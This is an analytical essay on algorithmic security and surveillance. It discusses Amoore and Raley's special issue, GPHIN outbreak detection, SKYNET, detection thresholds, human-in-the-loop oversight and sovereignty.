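Health authorities now take rumours and press reports seriously, where they once waited for a diagnosis. The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations gave this change legal force by allowing WHO to ask a government for information on the basis of an unofficial report. It is not clear that algorithms caused the change. ProMED was circulating unofficial reports before GPHIN existed, and the internet and the SARS epidemic probably did more to change the rules than any scoring formula.

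A report can now set off a response before anyone has confirmed it. The Canadian panel observed that GPHIN's "alerts" were not alerts under WHO's guidance, which reserves the term for events that someone has verified and assessed for risk. They were signals that somebody still had to interpret. In 2020, Canada received such signals early but was slow to use them. GPHIN had poor links to the people who assessed risk, and Canada's Auditor General found that the first assessments of the new virus did not consider the danger of a pandemic.

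According to *Catching the flu*, algorithms have moved "into the heart of global outbreak detection". Experts told the Canadian panel that the analysts were the heart of GPHIN. Both descriptions are defensible, since the analysts could not cope without the software, and the software depends on them to supply search terms and training examples and to judge doubtful cases. *Signals, signs and syndromes*, a later article on the European Union, describes a "blended" surveillance practice, which fits the Canadian evidence better than the idea of a turn to the algorithm does.

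The balance may have shifted again since 2021, when the panel wrote that there was "no substitute for human judgment". Language models have since become much better at reading and translating the news, tasks that took up much of the analysts' time. The analysts' knowledge of local politics and of which newspapers to trust would be harder to replace, as would a named person's responsibility for sending an alert.

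### Camouflage

Surveillance systems are designed to make a faint signal stand out from its surroundings, which camouflage is meant to prevent. Amoore and Raley present Silvia Mollicchi's article as a caution in an issue otherwise about making threats visible. They quote her description of camouflage as "the art of anticipating perception", which works by "impairing the capacity for making distinctions".

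An algorithm can design camouflage by trial and error. A program generates a batch of patterns, and observers try to spot each one against pictures of, say, woodland. The program keeps the patterns that took longest to find, mixes and slightly alters them to make a new batch, and repeats the test. This is called a genetic algorithm because it imitates natural selection. Fennell et al. (2021) combined the method with neural networks and tests of perception to find the best colours for hiding in a given habitat from a given observer. Their study is about animal coloration and differs from Mollicchi's case, but it helps to explain why the observer matters so much in the editors' account of her work. A pattern selected because one kind of viewer fails to notice it might be spotted immediately by another kind.

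Mollicchi contrasts flatness with depth. Writers on military surveillance usually picture it as vertical, with a drone or satellite above its target. The editors contrast this picture with her "flattened" ways of imagining space, which "do not necessarily entail the view from above". In camouflage, depth would allow a viewer to separate a figure from its background. A good pattern removes that depth, so the soldier and the undergrowth seem to lie on one surface.

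Designers now test camouflage patterns against software as well as human eyes. IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* looks at printed patches meant to stop object-detection programs from recognising things in satellite and drone images. These can work, but a program that fails to recognise an aircraft may still find the patch. The patches are so easy to detect that IQT questions whether they count as camouflage.

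## What do the editors argue about knowledge, decision and sovereignty, and does it hold?

The three terms in the subtitle of Amoore and Raley's introduction, "Knowledge, decision, sovereignty", are steps in a single argument. Learning systems produce suspicions that nobody formulated beforehand, so the official who acts on a suspicion is not its only author. The editors conclude that authority has moved away from the individual official and the territorial state, where lawyers and political theorists usually look for it.

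### How a name reaches the screen

No analyst can read ten million records, so something has to bring a few to the analyst's attention. The editors call this "surfacing" and treat it as a defining feature of algorithmic security. They write that algorithms "authorize what or whom is surfaced" and that the analyst "cannot meaningfully access" the process.

They call the reasoning behind it abductive, as when someone finds the street wet in the morning and concludes that it rained overnight. The conclusion could be wrong, since a street-cleaning lorry would also leave the street wet. The term fits learning algorithms awkwardly, because an abductive inference ends in an explanation and a risk score of 0.83 is not one. These algorithms generalise from past cases to new ones, which is more often called induction, the word Heath-Kelly uses for the thinking behind Prevent.

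People tend to supply the explanation afterwards. For *Decisions at the data border*, Hall (2017) interviewed 25 staff, known as processors, at a European centre that screens airline passengers around the clock. She agreed not to name the centre, and security rules kept her from watching them work. The processors check two kinds of alert. Some come from software that compares passport and visa details with watchlists. Others come from rules that users write for airline booking records, for example to pick out people on a certain flight who got their tickets three days before it. One processor said that a frequent budget traveller to the Mediterranean could be a cigarette smuggler, a golfer or an expatriate. The computer had supplied only the pattern, and the processor's three hypotheses to explain it are abduction in the full sense.

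Hall's processors also understood more about the process than the editors' account suggests. The watchlist software rated matches from 91 to 100, and the processors knew that even a 100 could be wrong. They also knew this was because the software treated a birth year of 2011 as a near match for 2001, which differs by only one digit. But watchlist matching and hand-written rules are much easier to understand than a neural network. Hall quotes a software company's description of a third method, "speculative analytics-based targeting", which looks for patterns without starting from a rule. The claim that analysts have no access is most plausible for this method, which her interviews barely cover.

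At the end of the introduction, Amoore and Raley say that algorithmic systems are "in fact not inscrutable". This seems to contradict what they said about the analyst, but both statements can be true if they concern different people and questions. An analyst on a night shift may have no way of finding out why a particular name came up, while a researcher with a year can find out how that type of program works. In *Doubtful Algorithms*, an essay she finished after the special issue, Amoore points out that computer scientists openly discuss most algorithms in journals while they are still experimental, often years before anyone sells them.

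Knowing the method doesn't necessarily explain the result, though. Aradau and Blanke (2022), in *Algorithmic Reason*, examined software from CivicScape, a predictive policing company that had put its code online in response to public concern about discrimination. The company hadn't published sample data, so they used Chicago police crime records and set up their own computing environment. They could follow the steps the software took but could not fully reproduce its algorithms. Someone the police stopped because of such a forecast would be much less able to question it.

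### Targets without a description

The editors focus mostly on machine learning, but several of their cases depend on vote counts, keyword scores or trained staff. These cases provide a lot of evidence about surfacing but little about programs that generate their own targets.

Aradau and Blanke found better evidence in the documents Edward Snowden disclosed. Intelligence agencies had long used contact chaining, in which an analyst starts with a known suspect, lists the people the suspect phones, and then lists the people they phone. Anomaly detection needs no known suspect. It searches the whole network for parts with an unusual shape, such as a small group who often call each other and rarely call anyone else. Aradau and Blanke (2017) argue in *Governing others* that this changes who counts as dangerous. The "other" is now an anomaly, perhaps only a small irregularity in the data, and no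 longer has to be a declared enemy or someone far from a social norm.

The NSA's SKYNET program, for example, used machine learning on mobile phone records to look for al-Qaeda's couriers, taking account of who travelled together, shared contacts or stayed overnight with friends. The NSA's slides singled out Ahmad Zaidan as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. The agency also recorded, apparently without seeing a problem, that he worked for Al Jazeera, whose Islamabad bureau he headed. A journalist who reports on militants presumably travels and makes calls much as a courier does.

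SKYNET also bears on the disagreement between Wilcox and Mike Hill over whether computation has left race and gender behind. Aradau and Blanke list neither race nor gender among the system's inputs, which favours Hill. But they argue that the effects can still be racial, because the wider war exposes some people and not others to the risk of being killed over an odd phone record. Wilcox's claim still holds if it is about where governments use the system rather than the labels inside it.

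### Setting a threshold

In the second step of their argument, Amoore and Raley write that an algorithm contains "a teeming array of past human decisions", including which data to train it on, which version to use, how sensitive to make it and how to test it. By the time an officer sees a name, other people have made most of the choices that caused it to appear.

An invented example shows how much one of these choices can matter. A million people fly into a country in a week, and ten of them are suspects the police would want to stop. A program scores every traveller between 0 and 1, and officers spend 15 minutes checking each person who scores above a threshold.

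| Threshold | Travellers flagged | Suspects found | Innocent people flagged | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 5 | 495 | 125 |
| 0.6 | 10,000 | 9 | 9,991 | 2,500 |

The lower threshold finds four more suspects and brings 9,496 more innocent people under suspicion. The program can't determine whether this is worth it, because that depends on what the suspects might do and what happens to the people it flags. As at GPHIN, staffing also limits the choice. Twenty-five officers working 40 hours each have 1,000 hours a week, so they couldn't use the lower threshold even if everyone agreed it was right.

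Practitioners describe the choice in much the same way. Amoore quotes a machine-learning handbook's advice to consider whether alarms will come "at a rate for which you can handle making a response". A designer of border software told her he took his experimental model to the uniformed team in the next building to test it. In *The politics of artificial intelligence*, a 2018 interview, she told Woznicki that she had very often heard analysts and police say they could "just move the threshold" if the output wasn't useful.

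The example oversimplifies by stipulating that ten of the travellers really are suspects. Suchman, Follis and Weber, who edited another 2017 special issue, *Tracking and Targeting*, for *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, regard the claim that tracking technologies can identify legitimate targets for violence as "deeply problematic". If nobody can settle who is a legitimate target, the numbers in the table's third column can't be reliable, wherever the threshold is set.

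### The human in the loop

Amoore and Raley think that a human in the loop cannot carry the responsibility that others place on them. Governments and engineers often respond to worries about automation by promising that such a person will approve each decision or be able to stop it. The editors adapt a remark by Hayles, who wrote that what is lethal "is not the posthuman as such" but combining it with the old picture of a self-contained individual. For them, the danger is treating a drone pilot or border guard as someone who decides alone, when that person's perceptions and options come largely from a technical system. They add that this supposedly independent human was behind a great deal of violence in international relations, and so is an odd choice to safeguard ethics.

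The threshold example supports the editors in a way they don't mention. At a threshold of 0.9, an officer can clear the 495 innocent people but will never see the five suspects who scored too low. A human check on alerts can therefore correct false alarms but not omissions. Staff at Hall's centre also had less incentive to worry about omissions. "If we completely don't notice something, then I think we get away with it," one processor said, whereas mishandling an alert would mean serious trouble.

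Still, people can matter a good deal even in a loop like this. A processor described looking up a cigarette smuggler called Smith and noticing a second Smith on the same flight, with a worse travel history and no watchlist entry. Another had an alert for a Mohammed Ali, born on 1 January 1990, flying to northern Iraq. The man on the watchlist had the same name and birth date but was Afghan. The processor knew that officials often enter 1 January for people whose birthday they don't know, and dismissed the match because "an Afghan wouldn't want to go to Northern Iraq". The dismissal may well have spared an innocent man some trouble, but it rested on a generalisation about Afghans, and Hall doesn't report whether the dismissal was right.

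In *Doubtful Algorithms*, Amoore calls the human in the loop "an impossible figure", who can never meaningfully engage with all the doubts inside the calculation. That claim is too strong for the people Hall met, who routinely overruled the software. Hall distrusts both the idea that operators are passive and the reassurance that humans still decide. She also shows that the problem predates computers. In 1401 Jean Gerson, the chancellor of the University of Paris, wrote a treatise on telling true religious visions from false ones. He concluded that no general rule could do this infallibly, and that the Church's authorities had to rely on experience and intuition.

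### Who answers for an error?

Amoore and Raley ask who takes responsibility for the "errors, misfires, inconsistencies and mistakes" in their contributors' cases, but they don't answer the question. At Hall's centre, junior processors passed likely matches to senior ones, who told her that juniors "shouldn't actually be taking decisions at all". But a senior processor also denied making a decision, and described the job as giving officers at the port the information to make one. The idea of distributed agency describes this arrangement accurately, but it also gives everyone involved an excuse for not taking responsibility.

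Zaidan and another journalist sued the US government. Zaidan argued that the government had wrongly put him on its kill list. According to Aradau and Blanke, the government replied that he "merely engages in conjecture". But the facts that could have proved his case were secret.

Sharing a decision need not remove responsibility for it. Courts can hold a hospital liable for a mistake that no single nurse or doctor made. In the threshold example, somebody chose 0.9 for reasons they could have written down. Amoore says that choices about sensitivity and error are "never authored by a clearly identifiable human", but this is hard to reconcile with the operators who told her they could just move the threshold.

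Her own answer centers on doubt. Her example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. NASA had put the chance of a failed mission at 1 in 100,000. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster seals, warned NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA judged the evidence incomplete and launched at 28°F (−2°C). The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, later asked the engineers to write their own estimates of the chance of failure on slips of paper. Those who worked on the seals wrote 1 in 25, and those who worked on the engines wrote 1 in 200.

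Amoore reads Feynman as trying to bring back the doubts that the official figure had hidden, rather than to correct the figure. She thinks a neural network's output hides doubt in the same way, by reducing millions of uncertain weights to one number between 0 and 1. She thinks pointing out mistakes is not enough, because designers use them to adjust the next model. She is equally sceptical of calls to open the "black box", and wants critics to bring out the doubts of the people and devices involved. *Machine learning political orders* (Amoore, 2022) extends the worry to politics as a whole, which such systems reduce to the output of a model.

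This explains well what a single number conceals, but it is a weaker substitute for accountability. The engineers' doubts had reached NASA's managers, who overruled them, so people could identify who had ignored what. The official figure was also plainly too optimistic. Challenger exploded after only 24 successful shuttle missions, but the engineers who wrote 1 in 25 had the benefit of hindsight. Amoore herself wonders whether anyone could ask software designers for similar slips of paper, because their models keep absorbing errors. A modest version seems feasible, in which an agency records with each alert who set the threshold, when, and how many past alerts at that level had proved false. Amoore's 2020 book, *Cloud Ethics*, may come closer to this. According to the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *Louise Amoore*, the book examines how people could hold AI systems accountable by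 engaging with the conditions in which those systems operate.

### Sovereignty

Sovereignty appears in the introduction's title, but it has no section of its own and is not among the keywords. The editors use the word in two senses. In the first, the sovereign is whoever has the final say, and the editors complain that critics want to "reinstate the human as the proper figure of sovereignty". This largely repeats their argument about decisions.

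Aradau and Blanke develop this sense further by drawing on the philosopher Günther Anders, who observed that the man who released the bomb over Hiroshima did almost nothing physically and saw a mushroom cloud rather than the dead. Anders blamed a division of labour in which workers can no longer imagine what they help to produce. Aradau and Blanke think algorithmic decisions are similarly mundane. If a program uses only two features, such as luggage weight and length of stay, each traveller can be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper, and the program draws a line between the dots it will flag and the rest. Real systems use too many features to plot on paper, but what happens to a person still depends on which side of the line they fall, without a sovereign having decided their case.

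The editors' second sense of sovereignty is territorial. They say that data in the cloud sits in "offshore data spaces that defy conventional territorial jurisdictions". They develop the claim very little, and their example, the ICITE cloud, hardly shows states losing control, since it belongs to the US intelligence agencies. *Algorithmic Reason* quotes a better example from campaigners who challenged British mass surveillance at the European Court of Human Rights. Messages between two Londoners may travel through servers in California, where British bulk interception is likely to catch them and American agencies may share them. Two states may therefore be able to read the data instead of one when it leaves British territory.

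Amoore (2021), in *The deep border*, gave the territorial argument more substance. She describes neural networks as themselves "bordering devices", because they classify people and draw boundaries in data. Such a boundary can stop someone far from any frontier, for example during a visa application, but only because a state has the power to refuse the visa. Software that officials can't follow may now pick out suspects, but the state still has the authority to act on the results.

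### Work since 2025

Amoore can now pursue these questions on a much larger scale. Durham University's *Durham to launch Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life* (2025) announced that she would direct a new centre, under a scheme that awards up to £10 million over ten years. Its *Politics of Algorithmic Life Workshop* (2026) listed Wilcox among the speakers, on "War beyond the human". The programme says that machine learning is "tangibly" involved in sovereign power and violence through its use in selecting military targets and predicting who should face immigration enforcement. It also discusses how governments intervene in microchip supply chains, which gives the state a more prominent place than it had in 2017.

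The models have also changed. In *A world model*, Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024) study generative AI, in which developers first train a general model and then adapt it to particular uses. This adds to the editors' list of past decisions. A company may have chosen the training data years before a border agency or an army thought of using the model, and its engineers may never have considered that use.

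Research on human judgement continues to find what Hall found. NUPI's *Why AI and Automation Do Not Equal Better Security* reports that experience and judgement remain deeply embedded in detecting digital threats, despite the common assumption that AI improves cybersecurity. The question is becoming an administrative one in British policing, where the government launched a national centre called PoliceAI in June 2026. Responsible AI UK's *PROBabLE Futures* quotes the policing minister's promise to deepen work with academics who study probabilistic systems in law enforcement. Woodcock's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, examines war, law and AI.

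Amoore and Raley criticised human oversight as a safeguard, but European law has since adopted it for high-risk systems in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. In a podcast described by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Fink, who wrote a commentary on the article, warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to relax other safeguards, and says that the human should not be all that stands between a great decision and a disaster. Her advice keeps the practical core of the editors' criticism without giving up on human responsibility, but it may not help much in the cases the editors cared about most. Tech Policy Press' *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death by Design at Automated Borders* argues that legislators classed border systems as high-risk but made exceptions for law enforcement, national security and migration control, where oversight depends mainly on the agencies' and suppliers'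 own checks.
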